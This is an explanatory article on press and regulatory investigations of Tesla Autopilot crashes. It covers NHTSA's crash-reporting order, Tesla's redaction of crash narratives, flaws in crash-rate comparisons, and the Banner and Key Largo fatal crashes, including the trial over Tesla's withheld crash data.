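# Press investigations of Tesla Autopilot crashes by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal

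## Autopilot and the public record of its crashes

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance package. It steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in when something goes wrong. Tesla released the first version in October 2015 and included the package in nearly every new car from April 2019 until January 2026. Some of the crashes with Autopilot on were fatal, and in 2023 and 2024 the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal each tried to find out how many there had been and why the cars had crashed. Both newspapers worked from a public record that is large but has many gaps.

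### What the software does and what the driver must do

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable paid package, also handles city streets, traffic lights and turns. Despite the name, the driver also has to supervise FSD. In *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a page for customers in the United Arab Emirates, Tesla asks for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel in both cases and says the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

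Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, and Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, contains the definitions that matter legally. A Level 1 system helps with steering or with speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once under some circumstances, but the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". Only at Level 3 does the car do all the driving for a stretch, with a driver who must take over when prompted. A driver using a Level 2 system therefore has to keep watching for danger, even after an hour without a mistake by the car. People are bad at this, and their attention drops once they have come to trust a system that usually works, a problem called automation complacency.

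For years Tesla monitored drivers' attention through the steering wheel. A sensor detects the slight turning force (torque) of a hand resting on the wheel. If it detects none for a while, the car shows a warning, then sounds one, and eventually shuts off Autosteer. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road, and some drivers fooled the sensor by hanging a weight on the rim. In 2021 Tesla also began monitoring drivers with the cabin camera above the rear-view mirror, in cars that had one.

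The software uses eight cameras around the car to monitor the road. Older cars also have a forward radar, which directly measures the distance and closing speed of objects. Tesla began leaving the radar out of new cars in 2021 and relying on cameras instead. The same cameras can record a crash, so their footage shows investigators roughly what information the software had.

Tesla has discontinued Autopilot in North America. On 23 January 2026 Electrek (2026), a news site about electric cars, reported that Tesla had removed Autosteer from new cars and left only the cruise control. According to CBT News, a trade outlet for car dealers, the change covers the United States and Canada, where buyers who want the car to steer now need FSD at $99 a month. Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* added that Tesla would stop selling FSD as a one-time purchase in February, leaving the subscription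 as the only option. Electrek saw the change as a somewhat desperate response to weak demand and profits, while Ro (2026), in *Tesla discontinues the Autopilot feature on its US vehicles*, thought it likely that Tesla was reacting to California, which had threatened to suspend Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days over misleading advertising. The change applies to new cars, and those that Tesla sold with Autosteer over the previous decade are still on the road.

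### Who holds the evidence

After a Tesla crash, police can examine the positions of the vehicles and the damage, and take statements from drivers and witnesses. Their reports go into state files. But officers at the scene have few ways to tell whether Autopilot was on, other than asking the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, studies a small number of road crashes in depth. It publishes findings and recommendations but cannot force anyone to follow them. NHTSA is the enforcement agency and can investigate a suspected defect, demand information and order a recall. Before 2021, NHTSA often did not learn of these crashes promptly. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the guide to its crash data, describes the earlier sources of notification as limited and inconsistent across manufacturers.

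Tesla usually has the best evidence. When one of its cars crashes, the car saves a file of camera images and software data, called a collision snapshot, and uploads it to the company. The file can show whether Autopilot was on, how fast the car was going and what the driver was doing with the wheel and pedals. Outsiders can see it if Tesla hands it over, if a court compels the company to do so, or if someone recovers the data from the wreck. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accused Tesla of trying to hide crash data from the court in a case over a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury found the company partly liable and ordered it to pay more than $200 million.

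### The Standing General Order, step by step

In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which obliges named manufacturers to report certain crashes of cars with driver assistance or automated driving. According to IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, it is the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. NHTSA has amended it three times. Under the version in force since 16 June 2025, a manufacturer has to report a crash of a car with a Level 2 system when four things are true:

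1. The crash happened on a publicly accessible road in the United States.
2. The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended.
3. Somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user". The victim or the air bag can be in any of the vehicles involved.
4. The company has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source at all, including the car's own data, a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. It counts even if the company has not verified it.

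The company then has five calendar days to file. It does not have to look for further facts, but if it receives materially new ones, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Under the tighter early deadlines, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and again after ten days. NHTSA (2021) explained that the first report gave the agency prompt notice and the second gave the company time to collect the facts. An amendment that took effect in May 2023 added a five-day report for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, which Walters and Watkins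 (2023) wrote for their law firm's clients.

Early in 2025 there was talk that the new administration would repeal the order. NHTSA kept it but loosened it. Sidley, another law firm, judged in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some of the obligations but left the basic structure unchanged. NHTSA abolished the one-day report, stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, and no longer required monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. It also stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nobody went to hospital and no air bag deployed. A drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore result from the rule change alone. The newspapers did all their work under the earlier versions of the order.

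The order also has a gap in coverage that is likely to grow. A new Tesla with only cruise control has a Level 1 system under the order's definitions, so the order would not seem to cover a crash that happens with cruise control on.

The order remains in effect for now. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, NHTSA rejected a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems, saying the reports had informed numerous investigations. The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

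### What Tesla redacts

Each report is a form with fixed fields and a short free-text narrative. The fields cover the car's make, model and year, the month and place of the crash, the type of road, what the car hit, the worst injury alleged and whether the police investigated. NHTSA publishes the forms every month as a spreadsheet, after removing personal details such as the last six characters of the vehicle identification number.

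Companies may claim three items as confidential business information: the name or version of the driving system, the narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. To do so, a company ticks a box next to the field and sends NHTSA a letter with its reasons. The public spreadsheet then shows a redaction notice in place of the answer. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the key to the older spreadsheets, the notice records the company's claim and does not mean that the agency has ruled on it.

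NHTSA asks companies to keep confidentiality claims narrow and requires them to bracket the specific words in the narrative that they want hidden. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none. Tesla also files roughly 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes by September 2026, so its practice determines how much the public can learn from the data.

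In October 2025, a Tesla in Florida and another in Arizona stopped in live freeway lanes. Vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). The federal reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged and that each car was standing at 0 mph, but they do not show why the cars stopped. The software may have reacted to an obstacle that was not there, or the driver may have braked or fallen ill. The narratives in the reports might have settled the question, but Tesla redacted both.

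The Washington Post sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the hidden fields, and both NHTSA and Tesla opposed their release. Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. The Post replied that drivers can already see which versions their cars run, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment*. That is a fair answer about the versions, but it doesn't address the narratives. In April 2026 a federal judge in Washington mostly sided with Tesla. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), reported that the judge found both the versions and the narratives confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm. The judge held that NHTSA had not shown any such harm from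 disclosing the operational design domain. In September, Lambert and Popa found that field still blacked out.

Tesla asks for the same protection when NHTSA follows up on a report. In a letter of 9 March, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), the company sought confidentiality for marked material on eight incidents about which the agency had requested data.

### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

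Without the narrative, the most striking detail in a report is that a system was engaged, which readers can easily take as an explanation of the crash. The order defines "engaged" very broadly, to include any use within 30 seconds of the crash. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers more than half a mile in that time. The data therefore include crashes in which the driver switched Autopilot off 20 seconds before hitting something, as well as those in which the driver tried to switch it on and failed. NHTSA defends the long window in its 2026 notice because handing control from car to driver takes time, and drivers can be confused about which of them has it. Without any window, the record would omit a crash in which Autosteer shut off a second before impact, which seems the worse error.

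A crash can count as one with Autopilot engaged even if another driver caused it by running a red light, or the Tesla's own driver overrode the software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

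The public data also don't distinguish between Tesla's two products, Autopilot and FSD. The form in use until June 2025 recorded the engaged system only as driver assistance, automated driving, or unknown. Both products are driver assistance, and Tesla's redactions include the version, which would tell them apart. This is presumably why Lambert (2026), an article about a fatal crash in New Jersey, has to name both in its headline, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*.

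Comparisons between manufacturers are even less reliable. Tesla can learn of a crash from the car almost immediately, while a company whose cars transmit little may learn of one only when the owner complains, or never. This difference alone raises Tesla's share of the reports. The order also doesn't collect data on how many miles people drive with a system on, or on what types of road, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Tesla's drivers probably cover more miles with such systems than any other company's, as Lambert concedes. In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to add mileage to the reports. It declined because it uses the order to spot possible defects early and can request mileage in an investigation.

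A report, then, is a lead that somebody has to follow up. The two newspapers did so in five investigations:

- **June 2023:** the Post counted 736 crashes in NHTSA's data.
- **August 2023:** the Journal used a Tesla's own video and data to examine its collision with a parked police vehicle in Texas.
- **October 2023:** the Post reconstructed a fatal crash that had happened in Florida in 2019.
- **December 2023:** the Post looked at crashes on roads for which Tesla had not intended Autopilot.
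- **July 2024:** the Journal matched redacted federal reports to state crash reports and obtained video and data from crashed cars.

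## The Washington Post's count of 736 crashes

On 10 June 2023, Faiz Siddiqui and Jeremy Merrill reported in the Washington Post's *17 fatalities, 736 crashes* that Teslas with Autopilot on had been in 736 US crashes since 2019, far more than the public had known about. They counted the crashes in spreadsheets that NHTSA publishes under its reporting order. They put the total for all manufacturers at 807, about 91% of them Tesla's. Subaru came second with 23. At least 17 of Tesla's crashes were fatal, 11 of them since May 2022. Four of the fatal crashes involved a motorcycle and one an emergency vehicle. The Autopilot figures include crashes involving FSD because Tesla's redactions kept the reporters from telling the two apart.

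Tesla did not respond to the Post. NHTSA responded that a report of a crash with driver assistance on does not mean the technology caused the crash.

### The school-bus crash

The article opens with a crash in Halifax County, North Carolina, in March 2023. Tillman Mitchell, 17, had just stepped off a school bus with its stop sign out and red lights flashing when a Tesla Model Y, allegedly on Autopilot, hit him at 45 mph without slowing down. Two days later a hospital spokesperson described his condition as good, according to Insurance Journal's *NC Authorities Trying to See if Tesla was in Autopilot* (2023). The Post reported that he had fractured his neck, broken a leg and needed a ventilator, and that in June he still had memory problems and trouble walking.

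Police charged the driver, a 51-year-old dentist, with reckless driving and passing a stopped school bus, among other offences. They said he had attached weights to the steering wheel so that Autopilot would detect hands on it. Mitchell's great-aunt blamed the crash on too much trust in the technology, which the Post equated with automation complacency. That term fits only loosely, because a driver who attaches weights has decided in advance to defeat the check for hands on the wheel.

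### Testing the count

*Tesla's semi-autonomous driving tech killed 11 people in the US*, from the Australian site CarAdvice, also used the federal data but counted 916 crashes up to mid-April 2023, 754 of them Tesla's. Its count is 18 higher than the Post's for Tesla and 91 higher for all other manufacturers combined. Honda accounts for nearly all of the latter difference. CarAdvice lists 108 Honda crashes, whereas in the Post's data Honda can't have had more than Subaru's 23.

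CarAdvice noted the mismatch without explaining it. The most likely reason is that the counts differ in how they treat crashes where nobody knew whether the system was on. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), which covered the first months of the order, sorted crashes by the system each car had, whether or not the manufacturer knew it had been in use. A company that hears of crashes mainly from its customers would often have to report "unknown". The Post mentions such unknown cases, including three deaths, and seems to have excluded them from its main count. If so, 736 is the stricter figure. The recount lowers Tesla's share to 82% but barely changes the number of Tesla crashes.

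The claimed growth is harder to defend. Common Dreams' *Tesla Leads Industry for Crashes and Deaths Involving Driver-Assistance Tech* shows that Siddiqui announced the article on Twitter by saying Autopilot crashes had "nearly tripled in the past year". He was presumably comparing 736 with the 273 Tesla crashes in NHTSA's first release, which Newser's *Tesla Leads Carmakers in Undesirable Category* reported in June 2022. But both numbers are running totals, so the 736 includes the 273. The first release covered about ten and a half months, and subtracting its crashes leaves 463 for the following eleven months. The monthly rate therefore rose by about 60%, from roughly 26 crashes to 42.

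Even that may be too high, because late reports have since added crashes to the early months. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), which uses the fuller data, gives 180 Tesla crashes for the first half of 2022 and 261 for the first half of 2023, an increase of 45%. The Post also wrote of a surge over four years, which the data can't support because companies only began reporting in mid-2021. NHTSA's first release had just 25 crashes, from all manufacturers, that were older than that or had no date.

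The number of crashes grew fastest later. Electrek counted 269 Tesla crashes in the first half of 2024, 476 in the same period of 2025 and 826 in the same period of 2026.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA safety adviser, told the Post that FSD was a likely cause of the rise. In little more than a year, FSD had grown from about 12,000 users to nearly 400,000 and had brought Tesla's driver-assistance software onto city streets. Cummings also said that Tesla was having "more severe — and fatal — crashes than people in a normal data set". This comparison is shaky because the reporting order leaves out most minor crashes, so deaths will make up a larger share of crashes in the federal data than in police records, regardless of whether the driver or the software was steering.

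The injury data are also poor. The Post found 17 fatal crashes but only five serious injuries, an implausible ratio for real traffic. Manufacturers usually hear about deaths but may never learn of nonfatal injuries such as broken legs. In NHTSA's 2022 report, they had given the severity of injuries for only 98 of 392 crashes.

Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that the high number of crashes was a cause for concern, but that one would need to know whether the crashes were actually worse or Tesla's customers were driving far more miles with Autopilot on. Checking this requires mileage data that only Tesla has.

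### Tesla's miles between crashes

In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a later Post article, Tesla defended Autopilot with its own crash figures for the last quarter of 2022. Teslas on Autopilot had one crash for every 4.85 million miles, and Teslas without it had one for every 1.40 million. The US average, from 2021 data, was one for every 652,000 miles. Tesla called its evidence "incontrovertible". Taken at face value, the figures mean that Autopilot lets a Tesla go about 3.5 times as far between crashes.

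A gap of that size can appear even when the software does nothing for safety. Suppose that every car, with the system on or off, crashes once per 5 million miles on highways and once per 1 million miles in town. Drivers mostly use the system on highways, and they drive themselves in town. Over 100 million miles of each kind of driving, the result would be:

| | Highway miles | Highway crashes | Town miles | Town crashes | Miles per crash |
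|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 95 million | 19 | 5 million | 5 | 4.2 million |
| System off | 25 million | 5 | 75 million | 75 | 1.25 million |

The system looks more than three times safer, and all of the difference comes from where people switched it on.

The real difference between roads is smaller than in this example, and the transport researcher Noah Goodall has tried to measure its effect. His paper *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023) uses Tesla's quarterly figures from mid-2018 to early 2021, in which Autopilot had on average a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking on. The mix of roads came from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. In that study, roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the miles on Autopilot but only 30%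 of the others. In a separate study, 3,500 American drivers had about twice as many crashes per mile off the freeway as on it. With those numbers, the mix of roads alone would make Autopilot look about 37% safer.

After Goodall adjusted both groups to the same mix, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%. Autopilot did slightly worse in two of the eleven quarters. These are rough estimates, since most of the MIT data came from around Boston before 2019, and Goodall had to assume that the two-to-one ratio holds for Teslas. He also could not remove a possible bias in Autopilot's favor, because drivers often switch it off to change lanes or leave a freeway, and those harder moments then count as manual driving.

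Road type can't account for all of the 3.5-fold gap in Tesla's newer figures, however, and some of the rest may come from the baseline. Tesla used to publish two crash rates for cars driven without Autopilot, one for cars with their safety features on and one for cars with them off. In January 2023 it replaced both, for all past quarters, with a single rate for cars "not using Autopilot technology". Automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive, so the new rate should be close to the old one for cars with safety features on, which averaged 49 crashes per 100 million miles. Goodall (2023), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, found that the new rate averaged 72, which is close to the old rate for cars without the features.

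In 8 of 11 quarters the merged rate was higher than both rates it replaced, which is impossible for a plain average of the two. Tesla said it had removed double counts, faulty mileage records and events in which no air bag or other restraint had deployed. Goodall thinks some crashes and miles with safety features on may be missing, but he can't prove it from the published numbers. He discloses that he has been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla. The choice of baseline matters a good deal because at the old rate of 49, a Tesla without Autopilot would go about 2 million miles between crashes instead of 1.40 million.

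The comparison with the average American driver is flawed in a different way, because the two sides count different kinds of crashes. Tesla counts a crash when an air bag or another active restraint deploys. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla was comparing this count with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an air bag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters with air-bag crashes on both sides, Tesla's claim of ten times the distance between crashes fell to about three times. Benedetti warned that even this does not mean the software is three times safer, since other problems remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average US vehicle, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Tesla also ignores crashes that happen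 more than five seconds after the driver or the car switches the system off, while NHTSA's window is 30 seconds.

Tesla's own Autopilot figure has been getting worse. EVMagz reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for the third quarter of 2025, compared with one per roughly 7 million a year earlier. It was the third quarter in a row with more crashes, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*. In November 2025, Tesla switched to statistics for FSD alone. It now reports about 2.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, and gives separate baselines for highways and other roads.

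Splitting the figures by road type is an improvement, but Koopman doubts how Tesla has done it. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* he notes that drivers in Tesla's baseline crash almost three times as often off the highway as on it, whereas NHTSA finds that rural driving is nearly twice as deadly as urban driving. He suspects that Tesla may be leaving dangerous rural state routes out of its highway category. Some mismatch is expected, because he is comparing collisions with deaths, and crashes on fast roads kill more people on average. But nobody outside Tesla can check which roads are in which group. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims and urged it to collect data on mileage and road type.

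### NHTSA's sorting of 956 crashes

NHTSA could do something the Post could not, which was to look behind the redactions. In an investigation called EA22002, its staff reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. For 446 of them they studied video, data logs and the cars' event recorders in depth. For the other 510 they relied mainly on the narratives that Tesla withholds from the public, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks the crashes down as follows:

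| What NHTSA found | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
| FSD beta in use | 75 | 1 |
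| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency kept the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489, so about half of the crashes that at first looked like Autopilot crashes did not count in its case against Autopilot. The software may still have been at fault in some of the 489, which include crashes with too little data and crashes with FSD. But in 246 crashes, about a quarter of the total, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or the crash had nothing to do with it. These included 11 of the 29 fatal crashes. The Post's 736 crashes are a somewhat different set, but the 17 fatal ones probably include a few of the same kind.

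The table also provides a check on Cummings's explanation. NHTSA classed 60 of the 510 crashes from August 2022 to August 2023, about 12%, as FSD crashes, even though FSD spread to hundreds of thousands of drivers in that period. A few more FSD crashes may be in other rows. FSD probably contributed to the rise that the Post reported, but most of the crashes happened with ordinary Autopilot.

The 211 frontal collisions are the strongest evidence against Tesla, and that evidence doesn't depend on mileage. NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of them. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those crashes, including 19 where it would have been visible for at least ten. Where the agency could reconstruct the driver's reaction, 82% had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had still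 met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA gives the North Carolina crash as an example and judges that an attentive driver would have seen both the bus and the boy.

Drivers can switch off a Tesla's Autosteer unintentionally because a firm enough turn of the wheel cancels it. The cruise control stays on, so the car keeps its speed and drifts out of its lane. In the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in depth, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

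NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation in April 2024 after Tesla had recalled the cars, concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" did not suit such capable software. The agency did not base this on a crash rate, partly because it did not trust the available counts. The cars mostly send Tesla crash data only when an air bag or similar device has fired, and they need a working antenna and a mobile signal to do so. Air bags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no data from the car, so the true number was higher than any count based on Tesla's reports, including the Post's.

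## The Washington Post on crashes where Autopilot was not meant to be used

The Washington Post's *Inside the final seconds of a deadly Tesla Autopilot crash* (October 2023) reconstructs the death of Jeremy Banner, 50, whose Model 3 drove under a semi-trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, before dawn on 1 March 2019. A follow-up article that December, on Autopilot crashes on unsuitable roads, opens with a crash in Key Largo eight weeks after Banner's. Both drivers had switched on Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, where Tesla did not intend people to use it.

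### Jeremy Banner's last twelve seconds

The NTSB had investigated the crash and published the car's data log, which gave the reporters unusually good material. They built a 3D model of the highway from OpenStreetMap and satellite images, and moved the Tesla through it at the speeds in the log. The log also recorded when Autopilot's features went on and off. They placed the truck using diagrams, dash-cam stills and a surveillance video from the farm it had just left. Only the Post had obtained the video. The Post left Banner out of the animation because nobody knows what he was doing.

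Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020) gives the main timings from the NTSB's report. The distances below assume that the car stayed at its recorded speed of 69 mph, or about 101 feet per second.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Distance from the truck's path |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | Banner switches on the cruise control | 1,240 feet |
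| 9.9 | He switches on Autosteer | 1,000 feet |
| 7.7 | The car stops detecting hands on the wheel | 780 feet |
| 1.6 | Last moment for braking, according to the Post | 160 feet |

The last row gives the Post's main finding, that braking 1.6 seconds before impact could have avoided the collision. The paper took the braking distance from *Car and Driver*'s test of a similar 2019 Model 3. Stopping from 69 mph in 160 feet takes a deceleration of about 1 g, which is close to the limit for a road car. The finding therefore assumes a dry road, tires as good as those in the test, and brakes fully applied at the start of the 1.6 seconds.

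The 1.6-second figure also leaves no time for anyone to react, so it is a better measure of what automatic braking could have done than of what Banner could have done. A driver who needs a second and a half to see the danger and hit the pedal would have had to start about three seconds before impact, more than 300 feet away. The truck was crossing at about 11 mph, so if it was of ordinary length, its front was only just entering Banner's lane then. An attentive driver might well have slowed earlier, on seeing the truck roll past its stop sign, although it was dark.

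The software did not brake. Tesla told the NTSB that Autopilot's vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic. A former Autopilot employee told the Washington Post that trucks seen from the side were still a serious problem in 2021. From some camera angles, a trailer could seem to float 20 feet above the road, like an overpass.

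In *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Banner's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed through a design that let the driver disengage from driving and by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. The board faulted NHTSA for having no method of checking that manufacturers build in such limits.

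The car stopped detecting Banner's hands about two seconds after he switched on Autosteer, so his attention can't have faded over a long stretch of uneventful automated driving. If he relied too much on the software, he already trusted it before he switched it on. A slightly stricter version of Tesla's hands-on warning would not have helped much either, since Tesla said that roughly eight seconds without hands was too short to trigger it. A limit on where Autosteer can be used would have kept it off on that road.

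Banner's family sued. Tesla answered that the record "does not reveal anything that went awry" with the car and that Banner could have avoided the crash by paying attention.

### Limits by location

The Post published its second article, "Tesla drivers run Autopilot where it's not intended – with deadly consequences", on 10 December 2023 (Hope, 2023, *Tesla Issues Response Defending Autopilot*). The Post used federal databases, legal records and other public documents to identify at least eight fatal or serious crashes since 2016 in which Autopilot was on in places where it could not reliably operate, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla Autonomous Driving 'Serious Accidents' Confirmed in 8 Cases... Safety Controversy Continues*.

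Eight crashes is a minimum, and it can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Cases found this way are mostly those that led to a lawsuit or a federal investigation. The operational design domain field in NHTSA's crash reports would allow a proper count if Tesla did not redact it.

According to Tesla manuals and statements to regulators quoted by the Post, Autosteer is "intended for use on controlled-access highways" with a median between the two directions, clear lane lines and no cross traffic. The manual for the car in the Key Largo crash used the slightly broader phrase "highways and limited-access roads". Drivers could still switch Autosteer on elsewhere. This was unusual, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Washington Post Challenges Tesla on Autopilot*, because other carmakers often limit where their systems work.

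The NTSB had asked for such limits after a similar crash killed Joshua Brown in Florida in 2016. It sent its recommendations to six carmakers, and Tesla did not respond. The fullest summary of the Post's article, CleanTechnica's *Washington Post Asks Why Tesla Autopilot Can Be Used In Places Where...* (2023), describes what followed. After a fatal crash in 2018, Tesla told the board that limits would not be appropriate because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Elon Musk about it in August 2021 and said she never got an answer. NHTSA, which could have made a rule, told the Post that checking whether drivers use such systems only in the right conditions would be too complex and might not fix the problem. It preferred to focus on keeping drivers engaged.

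Tesla's position has some support in the engineering standard, which leaves it to the driver of a car with a Level 2 system to decide when to use each feature. But Philip Koopman told the Post in October that if a system turns on, at least some users will conclude "it must be intended to work there".

Steven Cliff, a former head of NHTSA, told the Post that the navigation system can detect whether the car is on an interstate. Tesla's reply to the article supports this, since the company said that in Key Largo Autopilot had restricted the car to 45 mph "based on the road type". The software could recognize the road as unsuitable for full speed but still let the driver use Autosteer there.

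### The Key Largo crash and Tesla's rebuttal

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S about 100 miles home from Boca Raton. He was on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road without a divider that ends at a T intersection. As he approached the intersection with Autopilot on, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt. The Post obtained the car's video, which shows it passing a blinking light and five yellow warning signs, and police footage in which McGee says he was "driving on cruise".

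Tesla rarely answers the press, but it posted a long rebuttal the next day. Apart from its miles-per-crash figures, the rebuttal is about this one case and can now be checked against the court record. The main source is Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), which sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial.

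Tesla's best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which any account of why the car didn't slow down has to include. Tesla accused the Post of failing to disclose that he had been pressing it to hold 60 mph, and that the car had told him cruise control would not brake. Both sides later agreed that he had overridden the 45 mph limit and was going 62 mph, so Tesla's figure was also closer than the Post's "about 70 mph".

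But McGee had not switched Autopilot off. He never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way, and the car kept steering. The message about braking was only visual and came 66 seconds before the crash. The next alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off with no cause given. The car's collision warning and emergency braking work at up to 90 mph, yet neither activated. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

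Tesla also wrote that McGee had taken responsibility and was not misled, over-reliant or complacent. He did testify that he knew the car was not self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. But he also said he thought a Tesla on Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and that his car's systems had malfunctioned. So Tesla's statement that he "didn't blame Tesla" is true only in the sense that he did not sue. Complacency more or less means expecting the car to save you, and a driver can expect that even when he knows he is responsible.

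McGee's record with the car also counts against Tesla. According to the plaintiffs' evidence, he had 23 "strikeouts" in three months, in which Autopilot locks out a driver who has ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot.

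Tesla also said that the complaint, in its December 2023 version, did not mention complacency or operational design domain. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint in March 2024, and by the trial both ideas were central to their case. Tesla was right that the victims' side had sued McGee and settled with him first, and that their complaint called him careless, but none of this rules out Tesla sharing the blame.

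The plaintiffs' experts also made concessions. One agreed that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers have at that intersection. Without Autosteer, though, McGee would have had to steer while he felt around for the phone, and few drivers would try that for long at 62 mph. Missy Cummings, a plaintiffs' expert who had earlier commented on the Post's crash count, had no study to support her view that the name "Autopilot" confuses drivers.

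### The trial and the missing data

Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages. The other two claims, defective design and failure to warn, went to a jury in Miami in July 2025.

Much of the trial concerned the crash file, or collision snapshot, from McGee's car. Thadani and Siddiqui traced what happened to it in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The car uploaded the file shortly after the crash, Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the company's copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the file, Tesla told them it had searched and found nothing.

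In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly. At a Starbucks near Miami airport, he searched a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and within minutes found the data, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged having had the file all along.

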